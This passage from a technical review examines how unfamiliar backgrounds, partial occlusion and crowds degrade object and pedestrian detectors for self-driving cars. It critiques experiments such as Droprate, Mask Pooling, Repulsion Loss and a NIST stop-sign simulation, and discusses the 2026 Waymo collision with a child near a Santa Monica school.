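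Zlotnikov and colleagues take this as evidence that an unfamiliar background stops candidates from forming. The measurements support a weaker claim, because if an unusual background cut an object's score from 0.6 to 0.005, the object would also count as having no candidate and drop out of the comparison of scores. The small fall in scores is therefore an average over only the objects that still had candidates. For Faster R-CNN, a more direct test would count the boxes that the first stage proposes, before the second stage scores them. The pattern was also less clear on artificial backgrounds. On blurry noise, candidates fell by 8.4% and scores by 6.3%, and on plain colours both fell by about 3%.

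### Why a perfect match is not best

In this experiment, all five detectors did best in the middle of the scale, where object and scene occur together about as often as chance would predict, and worse at both ends. A detector that had simply learned how likely each object is in each kind of scene should do best at the top, where the match is closest.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow limits on how an object appears in a familiar scene. A bus at a bus station normally has a certain size, position and lighting, and a pasted bus may fall outside those limits. Detectors learn no such limits for scenes they do not associate with buses, so a pasted bus cannot violate them there. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by correcting the size and position of the pasted bus.

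There are at least two other possible explanations. First, the backgrounds contained no detectable objects, and a bus station without people or vehicles is itself unusual. Second, the mix of classes may change along the NPMI scale. People appear in nearly every kind of scene, so their NPMI values should mostly be near zero, while the high values belong to specialised objects such as trains, which may be harder or easier to detect for reasons unrelated to the scene. Plotting the curve separately for each class would show whether the mix of classes matters.

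### Do the edited pictures look too artificial?

A pasted object can have a hard outline, the wrong brightness or leftover pixels from its old background, any of which could cause detection errors. To check this, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the single-object test with five levels of retouching, ranging from a raw cut-and-paste to a version that trimmed and softened the outline, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 30% and blurred it slightly. The size of the losses varied with the retouching, but the curves kept their shape. None of the levels added a shadow, matched the direction of the light or corrected the perspective.

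The table of candidates also suggests that pasting itself causes only a small part of the loss. Objects pasted onto the middle fifth of backgrounds lost only 3.6% of their candidates. If pasting does equal harm on every background, it accounts for at most about 3.6 of the 22.5 percentage points lost on the least compatible ones. But the harm may vary, since an object photographed in daylight looks more obviously pasted in a cellar than in a field.

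The strongest reply to the objection is a test on unedited COCO photographs. A scene classifier assigned each photograph a Places365 scene type, which gave an NPMI value for each of 36,335 objects in its real surroundings. All five detectors again did best on the middle fifth of objects ranked by NPMI. Compared with that fifth, they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth, and their average precision was 23% to 35% lower. In the most compatible fifth, they missed 8% to 23% more objects, and their average precision was 6% to 14% lower.

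Cut-and-paste editing cannot explain these differences, but other differences between the photographs could, because the objects were not held constant. A car in an unlikely scene may be a toy on a shelf or a small shape seen through a window, and some kinds of scene are more cluttered than others. The unedited photographs therefore avoid the artificial look of the edited ones but lack their control over the object. Since both kinds of photograph give similar results, context probably matters, but how much remains unclear. Comparing unedited objects of the same class, size and visibility would help.

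It is also uncertain how far this applies to driving. COCO's photographers usually framed pictures around something of interest, whereas a car's camera records whatever is in front of it. Backgrounds in driving images are far less varied than in COCO, which could make a detector trained on driving images more dependent on the background.

### Training on mixed-up scenes

If detectors depend on context because certain objects and scenes appear together in their training images, adding images that break some of those pairings should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained versions of YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 edited ones, with a different kind of edit for each version. On 990 unedited photographs, the versions trained with new backgrounds or with moved, turned or resized objects missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects than a version trained without edited images.

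The extra images reduced misses modestly in absolute terms, from about 122 to between 96 and 111. A version trained with blurry noise as the background did slightly better, with about 95. This suggests that the new backgrounds don't have to be realistic, or even be scenes.

It is hard to tell from the published figures whether the retrained detectors are really better, because they also made 22% to 36% more predictions. The version trained on new photographic backgrounds produced at least 300 extra boxes across the 990 photographs and found about 22 extra objects. The remaining boxes must be false alarms, duplicates or objects that the evaluation did not count, but the results include no false-positive figures for these versions. Lowering the original detector's threshold might have achieved something similar. The reported rise in AP does not settle the question either, because AP and misses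 per image add up to exactly 1.000 for every version, which would not happen if they were separate measurements.

The benefit was small on edited photographs. The version trained on new backgrounds kept 38.5% of its AP when tested on other new backgrounds, against 34.6% for the version without extra images. Both are far below the 93% that the published YOLO26M kept in the main test, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

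Training on new backgrounds also gave the detector an advantage of less than one point over the baseline on the other four kinds of edit. The paper reports this advantage as 11.3 points because it compares the retrained detector's average over those four with the baseline's average over all five, including new backgrounds, where every version did worst.

### Removing the road

Son and colleagues, whose hypothesis about roads and cars came up earlier, tested dependence on the background in street scenes. They trained a two-stage detector from the Detectron2 software library on Cityscapes. Using the dataset's pixel labels, they then set the detector's features to zero wherever the image showed road, left the rest alone and counted how many cars it still found. They call the loss the *Droprate*:

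Droprate = share of objects found before − share still found after

When the road features were removed, the share of cars the detector found fell from 76% to 65%, a Droprate of 0.11. It missed about one in seven of the cars it had found before. In Cityscapes, road had the strongest association with most classes of object. Removing the road features reduced detection much more than removing the sky features, especially for small vehicles.

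Some of this loss may have causes other than context. Training never includes large areas of zeros, so part of the effect could be a reaction to unfamiliar input. The comparison with the sky helps only a little, because cars touch the road but rarely touch the sky. Features near the edge of a car mix information from both sides, so zeroing the road also removes some information about the car. Smaller cars lose a larger share of their information this way.

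How much car detection relies on the road also depends on the training data. Son and colleagues repeated the measurement on Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated copies of five KITTI driving scenes. There, removing buildings gave the highest Droprate for cars, 0.03, so removing any one type of background made the detector lose at most about 3 cars in 100. They suggest that the close similarity between the frames affects the result. A network trained on hundreds of frames of nearly the same car may rely little on the car's surroundings to detect it.

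The diagrams can give a different impression because they also use a *normalised* Droprate, which shows how a class's total loss is divided among the types of background. By that measure, cars in Virtual KITTI have a strong tie to buildings, although hardly any cars stop being recognised when the buildings are removed. Small samples add to the problem. In a KITTI subset of 200 images, buses have a normalised Droprate of 0.67 for sky and 0.33 for vegetation, but the subset contains only 19 buses. The unnormalised figures of 0.11 and 0.05 correspond to two buses and one bus respectively.

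When random patches of the training images were hidden, fewer objects depended strongly on one type of background, and the Droprates were lower. Accuracy on Cityscapes images with artificial fog rose from 51.2 to 53.6 mAP (AP averaged over the classes, here with a required IoU of 0.5). But another result without hidden patches was only 46.3, so results from ordinary training varied by more than this gain. Detectors trained with ALDI++, which adapts them to new conditions by training them on images from those conditions, also did better in fog, even though they depended *more* on the background.

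### Streets with different surroundings

In *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix*, Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues (2021) replaced the roads in the Cityscapes validation images with textures such as water, sand and grass, and called the result Out-of-Context Cityscapes. They tested segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel rather than drawing boxes around objects. They measured mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true area of each class, averaged over all classes except road.

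An ordinary network's average score across classes fell from 76.5% to 54.5%. A network trained with Superpixel-mix, which swaps small patches between images along visible edges, fell from 79.0% to 59.2%, a drop only about 2 points smaller. These figures do not show how many cars or pedestrians the networks missed, because the average also includes classes such as pavement and buildings. In one example, the ordinary network labelled part of the sand as pavement, which Franchi and colleagues attribute to the people standing on it. Evidently, objects also affect how a network labels the scene around them.

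The closest equivalent to ContextShift for street scenes replaces the whole background. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) cuts the road users out of the Cityscapes validation images and places them on random images from BG-20K, a collection of 20,000 backgrounds. It tests detectors built on two networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller EfficientNet-B0, each with and without the paper's new mask pooling.

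| Detector | mAP on original streets | mAP on random backgrounds | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 43.1 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 with Mask Pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 | 19% |
| ALDI++ | 70.1 | 50.7 | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.9 | 9.2 | 77% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Mask Pooling | 54.7 | 43.8 | 20% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 detector lost a third of its accuracy and the EfficientNet-B0 detector more than three quarters. False alarms on the new background and missed pedestrians can both lower mAP, so these losses do not show directly how much recall fell. The pasted road users also have no ground beneath them, so the change is harsher than any a real street would present.

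The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of background. When the researchers placed all the road users on the same photograph and repeated this with five photographs, the ResNet-50 detector averaged 47.6 mAP, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. When each image had a different photograph behind it, the standard deviation between repetitions was only 1.1 points. An average over many backgrounds can therefore be stable even if the detector does very badly on some of them.

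In the same test, a ResNet-50 detector trained on Virtual KITTI fell from 82.1 to 67.1 mAP on random backgrounds, even though the Droprate in Virtual KITTI was low. The loss was smaller than in Cityscapes but still considerable. The Droprate measures the effect of removing one type of background at a time, so the detector can still use the others. The Droprate can therefore be close to zero for every type even if the detector depends heavily on the scene as a whole.

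Mask Pooling is designed to reduce this dependence early in the network. Ordinary max pooling passes on the highest value in a small window, whether it came from a pedestrian or from the wall behind her. Mask Pooling uses an outline of every object in the image to separate the two. If at least half the pixels in a 3×3 window belong to objects, it averages those pixels and ignores the rest. Otherwise it averages only the background pixels. Later layers still mix object and background, but they start from values that are less mixed.

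The comparison is unfair, however, because Mask Pooling needs the true outlines of objects during testing as well as training. The detector therefore receives a map of where the objects are before it detects them, which probably explains much of its 8-point lead on the original streets. A real car would have to get the outlines from another network, which would make mistakes and might itself depend on context.

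Son and colleagues measured how errors in the outlines affect accuracy. Enlarging the outlines by about 10% cut accuracy on the original Cityscapes streets from 73.6 to 65.6 mAP, almost exactly what the ordinary ResNet-50 detector achieved without outlines. Enlarging them by 20% cut it to 53.8, and shrinking them by 20% cut it to 49.0.

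## Partly hidden vehicles and pedestrians

The experiments with new backgrounds kept the whole object in view. On a real street, parked cars, hedges and other people often hide parts of pedestrians and vehicles. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that more than 70% of the pedestrians in the Caltech videos are partly hidden in at least one frame.

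### How much of an object is hidden

The occlusion ratio compares the visible part of an object with the whole:

occlusion ratio = 1 − visible area ÷ full area

Suppose the bonnet of a parked car hides a pedestrian below the hips. If her full box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the visible part is 40 wide and 60 tall, the occlusion ratio is 1 − 2,400 ÷ 4,000 = 0.4.

To measure how much of a person or vehicle is hidden, annotators have to guess its full area, because the hidden part is not in the image. Caltech's annotators draw one box around the visible part and another around their estimate of the whole person. CityPersons' annotators draw a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, guessing either end if they can't see it, and software adds a box whose width is 0.41 times the line's length. KITTI's annotators choose between "fully visible", "partly occluded" and "difficult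 to see" instead of giving a number.

A box drawn around the visible parts also includes any hidden gaps between them. If a lamp post 10 pixels wide runs down the middle of the same pedestrian, it covers a quarter of her box. But her left and right sides are still visible, so the tightest box around the visible parts is the full box, and the ratio is 0.

Gilroy and colleagues avoid this by estimating how much of the body's surface is visible. Their software locates points such as shoulders and knees, checks which are hidden, and adds up the areas of the visible body parts. The areas come from a version of the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. In the medical rule, the legs make up 36% of the body's surface, although they take up nearly half the height of a standing person's box. The two methods can therefore give quite different ratios for the same person.

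Datasets differ even more in how they label these ratios. A person who is 38% hidden has "low" occlusion in EuroCity Persons but "heavy" occlusion in Caltech and CityPersons, so a claim that a detector handles heavy occlusion means little unless it names the dataset.

### Lost evidence and unwanted features

Occlusion lowers a detector's score by hiding parts of a pedestrian, and lowers it further if the detector counts the covering object as evidence against a person. Suppose a much simplified detector divides a pedestrian's box into ten horizontal strips. It adds 1 to the score for each strip that looks like the matching part of a person and subtracts 1 for each strip that looks like something else. A fully visible pedestrian scores 10. If a car's bonnet covers the bottom four strips, she scores 6 if the detector ignores those strips and 2 if it counts them against her.

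The fall from 10 to 6 comes from lost evidence, which would affect any detector. The visible part of the pedestrian is the same at 6 and at 2, so the further fall comes from context dependence. Both effects are likely in real networks, because pooling and wide receptive fields mix the bonnet's features with the pedestrian's. The bonnet can also help detection. Street images often show a head and shoulders above a bonnet, so a detector may learn to treat the bonnet as a sign that the rest of a person is behind it.

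The scoring rule adds a difficulty of its own. If a detector draws its box tightly around the visible part of an object, and the annotators' box covers the whole object, then the visible box lies entirely inside the full one:

IoU = visible area ÷ full area = 1 − occlusion ratio

At the usual overlap cut-off of 0.5, a detector that boxes only the visible part of a pedestrian is counted as missing anyone who is more than half hidden, even if the box fits the visible part perfectly. For cars on KITTI, where the cut-off is 0.7, this happens once more than 30% of the car is hidden. To pass, the detector has to extend its box over the hidden part, using what it has learned about the proportions of bodies and cars and about where the ground is. Some of the reported drop in accuracy under occlusion therefore comes from failing to guess the hidden outline, which is less dangerous than failing to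 notice the pedestrian or car at all.

### Seven detectors from fully visible to almost invisible

Gilroy and colleagues built a test set to measure the effect of occlusion in finer steps than the usual two or three categories. It contains 820 people in 724 images, with at least 55 people in each ten-point band of occlusion, from 0–9% to 90–99%. In some images a real object hides the person, and in others the researchers pasted in an object. They tested seven detectors with published weights, all trained on COCO's everyday photographs. The mAP figures are averages over required IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, so they reflect how well the boxes fit as well as whether the detectors find people.

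| Detector | mAP, all people | Behaviour as occlusion rises |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 0.533 | Highest mAP up to 80% hidden |
| SSDlite | 0.464 | Finds most people up to 60% hidden, with very many false alarms |
| SSD | 0.412 | Same pattern as SSDlite |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.411 | Highest mAP above 80% hidden |
| R-FCN | 0.411 | Higher mAP than SSD above 60% hidden |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.398 | Finds fewer people than Mask R-CNN above 40% hidden |
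| RetinaNet | 0.361 | Finds markedly fewer people from 30% hidden |

Most of the detectors began to miss clearly more people when about 50% of the body was hidden. A box around only the visible part would also stop counting as correct at about that point, so the scoring rule may partly explain why detection worsened there. It can't be the full explanation, because Gilroy and colleagues measured how much of the body's surface was hidden, not how much of the box's area.

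Gilroy and colleagues found that detection generally got worse with increasing occlusion, both for the 568 people in the test whose heads were visible and for the 252 whose heads were not. The decline in the first group might seem surprising, since heads look much alike and usually stick out above parked cars, which could make people easier to detect.

SSD and SSDlite found the most people at high occlusion, but they raised about 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. In one image with a partly hidden pedestrian, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one scored 0.88. SSD returned 84 boxes, and the correct one scored about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, only Faster R-CNN would have detected the pedestrian. SSD's apparent advantage therefore comes at least partly from counting very low-scoring boxes. The weights for SSD and SSDlite also came from a different software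 library than the other five models' weights, and a lower default threshold in that library could produce the same pattern. The number of false alarms barely changed with occlusion, as expected if most were unrelated to the pedestrian.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all seven designs date from the 2010s and none of the networks had trained specifically on street images. The bands also contain few people. If a detector finds half of 55 people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so small differences between neighbouring bands are not meaningful. But newer detectors still have trouble with partly hidden objects, as the KITTI result from *Occlusion for Free* shows.

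The benchmark also cannot separate the effects of lost evidence and unwanted features, because both grow as more of the person is hidden. Covering the same part of the same person first with plain grey and then with a van would come closer to separating them.

### Why a hidden object makes context count for more

Bayes' rule can show how much more the surroundings count when most of an object is hidden. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the object's pixels and its surroundings are independent pieces of evidence,

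final odds = odds from the surroundings × strength of the visible evidence

In an invented example, the pixels showing a fully visible pedestrian are 100,000 times more likely if a pedestrian is there than if nobody is. Pixels showing just a shoulder and part of a head are only 20 times more likely if a pedestrian is there. The odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 10 at a spot on a busy pavement and 1 to 10,000 at a spot on a motorway.

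| | Fully visible | Mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Busy pavement | 99.99% | 67% |
| Motorway | 91% | 0.2% |

The surroundings make little difference to whether a visible pedestrian is detected, but they decide whether a partly hidden one is. A shoulder and part of a head are not enough for a detection on their own, but they are enough when the scene is a pavement. On a motorway, the scene lowers the score, so the system misses a woman standing behind a broken-down car. The low score is accurate, because such a patch on a motorway is rarely a person. But a car that could kill her needs a different rule for acting on that score, since even a 0.2% chance of a person may justify slowing down.

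### A test with groceries and litter

In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about the scene helps a detector identify partly hidden objects. They used photographs of ten grocery items in several places around one home, and TACO, a set of over 2,000 images of litter. Neither set resembles a street seen from a car, but the methods are simple enough to show how context can both help recognition and cause errors.

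Both methods start with a small network that labels the scene, such as a cupboard, a counter or a refrigerator. In the Scene Context Update, a YOLOv3 detector proposes boxes and gives each box a score for every likely object. Software then multiplies each score by how common that object is in that scene, and chooses the object *o* with the highest product:

P(*o* | box) × P(*o* | scene)

Suppose a bounding box in a refrigerator scores 0.5 for a can of tomato soup and 0.3 for a carton of orange juice. In this dataset, tomato soup makes up 0% of the objects in refrigerators and orange juice 21%. Multiplying each score by the object's share gives 0 and 0.063, so the label changes to orange juice. On a counter, where the shares are 12.3% and 3.8%, the label would stay tomato soup.

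The zero is a serious weakness because the rule can never recognise a soup can in a refrigerator, however clearly it is visible. A version for streets would likewise miss every pedestrian on a motorway if its training images showed none there.

The formula also counts some information twice. If the box and the scene are independent once the object is known, the correct product is P(*o* | box) × P(*o* | scene) ÷ P(*o*), where P(*o*) is how common the object is overall. Without that division, common objects score too high relative to rare ones. The box and the scene are not really independent here, because YOLO processes the whole image and may already have used the scene in its score.

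King and colleagues' other method, Multi-Network Fusion, trains a separate detector for each kind of scene and uses the scene label to choose between them. The table shows results for partly hidden groceries, with all detectors trained on partly hidden items.

| | YOLOv3 alone | Scene Context Update | Multi-Network Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all items | 70.3% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Rice pilaf, precision | 33.3% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
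| Orange juice, precision | 72.7% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Orange juice, recall | 53.3% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| Can of soymilk, recall | 88.9% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The Scene Context Update raised recall by 0.7 percentage points, or about one more object found in every 140. Precision rose for three items, fell for four and stayed the same for three. It fell for orange juice because the rule gave that label to more items that were something else, as one would expect for an object that is common in refrigerators.

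Multi-Network Fusion's reported results were much better, but the comparison is weak. The test would need at least 45 soymilk cans to produce recalls of both 88.9% and 80.0% on the same set, which is a lot for a dataset of 750 partly hidden objects of ten kinds, so the two figures probably come from different sets of objects. The training and test pictures also come from the same few places in one home, so the results don't show how well the method recognizes a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

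The Scene Context Update can also only relabel boxes that the detector has already proposed, so knowing the scene doesn't help when the detector has no usable box for a small or hidden object. The litter images show this limit. Cigarettes make up 27% of the objects on pavements, counting the ten most common kinds of litter, so the scene strongly favours them, yet precision and recall for cigarettes were zero for YOLOv3 and for both context methods.

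King and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of hidden and fully visible items worked better than training on either alone. In Braun and colleagues' EuroCity results, adding hidden pedestrians to the training data improved detection of hidden pedestrians but slightly worsened detection of visible ones.

### Limiting the weight of context

CompositionalNets address the bonnet problem more directly. King and colleagues describe them as networks that identify which regions of the image belong to whatever is hiding the object, then classify the object from the remaining regions. In the example with ten strips, if they correctly left out the four strips that show the bonnet, the score would rise from 2 to 6. They cannot recover the other 4 points, because that evidence is missing from the image.

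Leaving out the bonnet still allows the street behind the pedestrian to influence the score. Context-aware CompositionalNets therefore represent the object and its context separately and limit how much context counts, so that it cannot outweigh the visible parts. A weighted average illustrates the principle:

score = (1 − ω) × object score + ω × context score

With ω = 0.2, a pedestrian whose visible parts score 0.8 gets 0.64 even if the context score is 0. Multiplying the two scores, as the grocery rule does, would give 0. An empty stretch of pavement with an object score of 0 and a context score of 1 gets only 0.2, too little for a detection at a threshold of 0.5. The drawback is that context helps little when a pedestrian is almost completely hidden. If her visible parts score 0.3, even a context score of 1 raises her total only to 0.44.

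King and colleagues note that CompositionalNets classify partly hidden objects better than ordinary deep networks do, but still struggle when most of the object is hidden. They are also worse than ordinary networks at telling fully visible objects apart. For a car, this weakness would outweigh the benefit if it applied to the whole image, since most of the road users who matter at any moment may be in plain view. King and colleagues add that models built from parts tend to need too much computation for real-time use.

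### A stop sign behind an ambulance

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST tested whether a car would detect a partly hidden stop sign in time, which a single image cannot show. They used the driving simulator CARLA to send a car towards the sign at a steady 30 mph. Two versions of the YOLO detector and three transformer detectors, all trained on COCO, processed the view from the car's front camera.

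The test compares the detectors' confidence with the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance in metres = *s* × *r* ÷ 3.6 + *s*² ÷ (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.25, the total stopping distance roughly doubles to 50.7 metres.

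Vassilev and colleagues set the stopping distance at 25.55 metres. They required the average confidence of the five detectors to reach 0.75 before that point and stay there. They counted any individual score below 0.20 as zero. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising. The table shows some of the worst cases, in which an object hid part of the sign.

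| What hid the sign, and conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear day | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Ambulance, rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, heavy rain and fog in low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |

On the clear day, confident detection came only when the car was 13.5 metres away. At 30 mph, a car covers that distance in one second, which is just enough time to react and leaves none to brake. Darkness, rain and fog delayed detection by another 2 metres or so, which suggests that the ambulance caused most of the delay.

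Confidence sometimes fell as the car got closer. In the rain at night, the average climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and then recovered. With the tree, it briefly exceeded 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell well below that. Vassilev and colleagues worry that such a drop could make a car stop braking after it had started. This risk is hard to judge from an average over five detectors, because the average would fall by 0.13 if just one detector no longer detected a sign it had scored at 0.65.

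The ambulance cases also don't separate slow detection from a blocked view. Vassilev and colleagues class the ambulance as "moderate" occlusion throughout, but the share of the sign that it hides changes with the car's position. The near-zero average from all five detectors at 25 metres may mean that the sign was barely visible from there. If so, a better detector would not have helped much, and the car should have been more careful about what the ambulance might be hiding. Reporting the occlusion ratio at each distance would help tell the two problems apart.

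These cases are a selection from two sets of experiments, one with 972 scenarios and the other with 1,056. The detectors comfortably met the requirement in many of the other scenarios, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often. In a small number of tests with a camera on a real car, detection got worse in difficult conditions, as it did in the simulation. A stop sign is in some ways easier to detect than a pedestrian because it keeps its shape, stays in place, and may already be on the car's stored map.

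### When nothing is visible: the Santa Monica collision

At an occlusion ratio of 1, the pedestrian is completely hidden from the camera, so no camera detector can find her. Context is then the only visual evidence the car has. It is enough to justify driving more slowly in case somebody steps out, but not drawing a box around a particular person.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, has reconstructed the event from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane at about 8:30 am. The girl got out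 of the fifth one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo says that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo.

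If that figure is right, the car detected the girl soon enough after she came into view to do most of its braking. With the formula and dry-road friction that Vassilev and colleagues use, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.5 metres, and stopping completely would have taken only half a metre more. At 17 mph the car covers half a metre in less than a tenth of a second, so even a very short delay in recognising a half-visible child matters at this range. Waymo has not published how much of her was visible when the car first detected her. Its cars also carry lidar and radar, so the collision is not evidence about camera detectors alone.

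Speed mattered at least as much as detection. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253) would have been more than enough to stop it from 15 mph (15² = 225). The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If the car had still been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just short of her, provided that the impact speed Waymo reported is accurate.

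The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, is mainly investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child was careful enough so close to a school at drop-off time. Its preliminary evaluation, opened on 28 January, covers an estimated 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police told reporters that the girl had crossed away from the crossing guard and outside a crosswalk, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

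According to NHTSA's opening document, a double-parked SUV hid her, but the NTSB, drawing on the video, describes a queue of waiting cars. The difference affects what the car could have predicted, because cars queuing near a school at half past eight are quite likely to let children out.

NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. As of the NTSB's account of 3 March, all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome.

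## Neighbouring objects: crowds, companions and carried things

Pedestrians often block a detector's view of other pedestrians. When they do, the software that removes the detector's duplicate boxes can treat two people as one, a problem that does not arise when a parked car blocks the view. A network can also learn to rely on neighbouring objects of other kinds, such as a monitor to recognise a keyboard, or cars to tell a road from a pavement.

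### How one pedestrian's box deletes another's

*Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) removes a detector's duplicate boxes. The software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold. It then does the same with the next-highest-scoring box that remains, and continues until every box has been kept or deleted.

Suppose two pedestrians each fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one stands 10 pixels to the right of the other. Their boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With an NMS threshold of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box, even if the detector found both people and placed both boxes perfectly. For two boxes of this size that are *d* pixels apart,

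IoU = (40 − d) ÷ (40 + d)

so a threshold of 0.5 leaves only one box for any two people less than about 13 pixels apart. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would save the second person in the example. But it would also save a duplicate box 8 pixels away from the first (IoU 0.67), which would then count as a false alarm. Overlap alone cannot show whether two boxes belong to one person or two.

Engineers built in this dependence on context, separately from anything the network learned. If an advertising column hid the same part of the second pedestrian, her visible pixels would be the same, but there would be no other pedestrian's box to delete hers.

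The danger depends on what the two people do next. If they are 1.8 metres tall, 10 pixels correspond to about 18 centimetres at their distance from the car, so a car that brakes for one also brakes for the other. But if one steps into the road while the other stays on the kerb, the tracker may have only one path for both of them.

### Counting the misses in crowds

In *Repulsion Loss*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2017) measured how much crowds contribute to missed detections. They trained a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 network on CityPersons and examined its errors on the validation images. The "reasonable" subset of these images contains 1,579 pedestrians, of whom 810 were partly hidden, with an occlusion ratio of at least 0.1. Of those 810, 479 also overlapped another pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.1, which the researchers call crowd occlusion. Partly hidden pedestrians accounted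 for about 60% of all misses, and crowd occlusion accounted for nearly 60% of the misses among partly hidden pedestrians.

The last figure is high largely because 479 of the 810 people, or 59%, were in crowds. The detector therefore missed them about as often as it missed people hidden by other things. The log-average miss rates are also similar, at 19.1% for crowd occlusion and 18.6% for all partly hidden people.

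Crowds stand out as a source of misses only at a lower score threshold. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold until false positives rose from 100 to 500, the crowd's share of misses among partly hidden people rose from 60.7% to 69.2%. The detector was then about one and a half times as likely to miss someone in a crowd as someone hidden by another kind of object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) could explain this pattern, because a lower score threshold recovers people with low scores but not people whose boxes NMS has deleted.

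Even so, NMS would rarely delete a well-placed box in the reasonable subset, which leaves out anyone more than 35% hidden. At 35%, two side-by-side boxes of equal size have centres 26 pixels apart and an IoU of only 0.21. But because the two people look alike, the detector can place the box for the person behind too close to the person in front. A box halfway between them has an IoU of 0.51 with each, so NMS at a threshold of 0.5 would delete it as a duplicate of the front person's box. Wang and colleagues also see poor placement as the main effect of crowds, which NMS then turns into missed people.

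Crowds also cause false alarms. About 20% of the detector's false positives touched at least two real pedestrians. The detector often gave these false boxes high scores, and some of them enclosed several people at once.

### A penalty for drifting towards the neighbour

Ordinary training penalises a box only for its distance from the person it belongs to. A box that is 5 pixels too far left costs the same whether it covers empty pavement or another person. Repulsion Loss adds two penalties:

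loss = attraction + α × overlap with a neighbour + β × overlap with the neighbours' predicted boxes

The attraction term is the ordinary penalty. The first new term adds a penalty of −ln(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of the neighbour's true box that the predicted box covers. For the two people 10 pixels apart, a perfectly placed box covers 75% of the neighbour's, which gives a penalty of 1.39. The penalty rises to 1.74 if the box slides 3 pixels towards the neighbour and falls to 1.12 if it slides 3 pixels away. This term therefore pushes even a perfect box away from the neighbour, and the attraction term has to hold it in place.

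The second new term penalises overlap between predicted boxes that belong to different people, which makes NMS less likely to delete one of them. The table gives log-average miss rates on CityPersons.

| Pedestrians | Ordinary training | Repulsion Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable subset | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| At most 10% hidden | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| 10% to 35% hidden | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| More than 35% hidden | 60.6% | 56.9% |

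The improvement is largest for hidden people, as intended, but the miss rate for heavily hidden people is still above 50%. The improvement also depends on the score threshold. With only the first new term, the detector missed about 10% fewer people in crowds than the ordinary detector at a threshold of 0.9, but just as many at 0.5. A car that already uses a low threshold might therefore gain little.

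### Detectors that do without NMS

Many transformer detectors have no NMS step. They start from a fixed number of *queries*, lists of numbers that can each produce one box. During training, software assigns each real person to exactly one query and penalises any other query that returns a box for the same person. The network learns not to produce duplicates, so it can in principle return separate boxes for two people 10 pixels apart.

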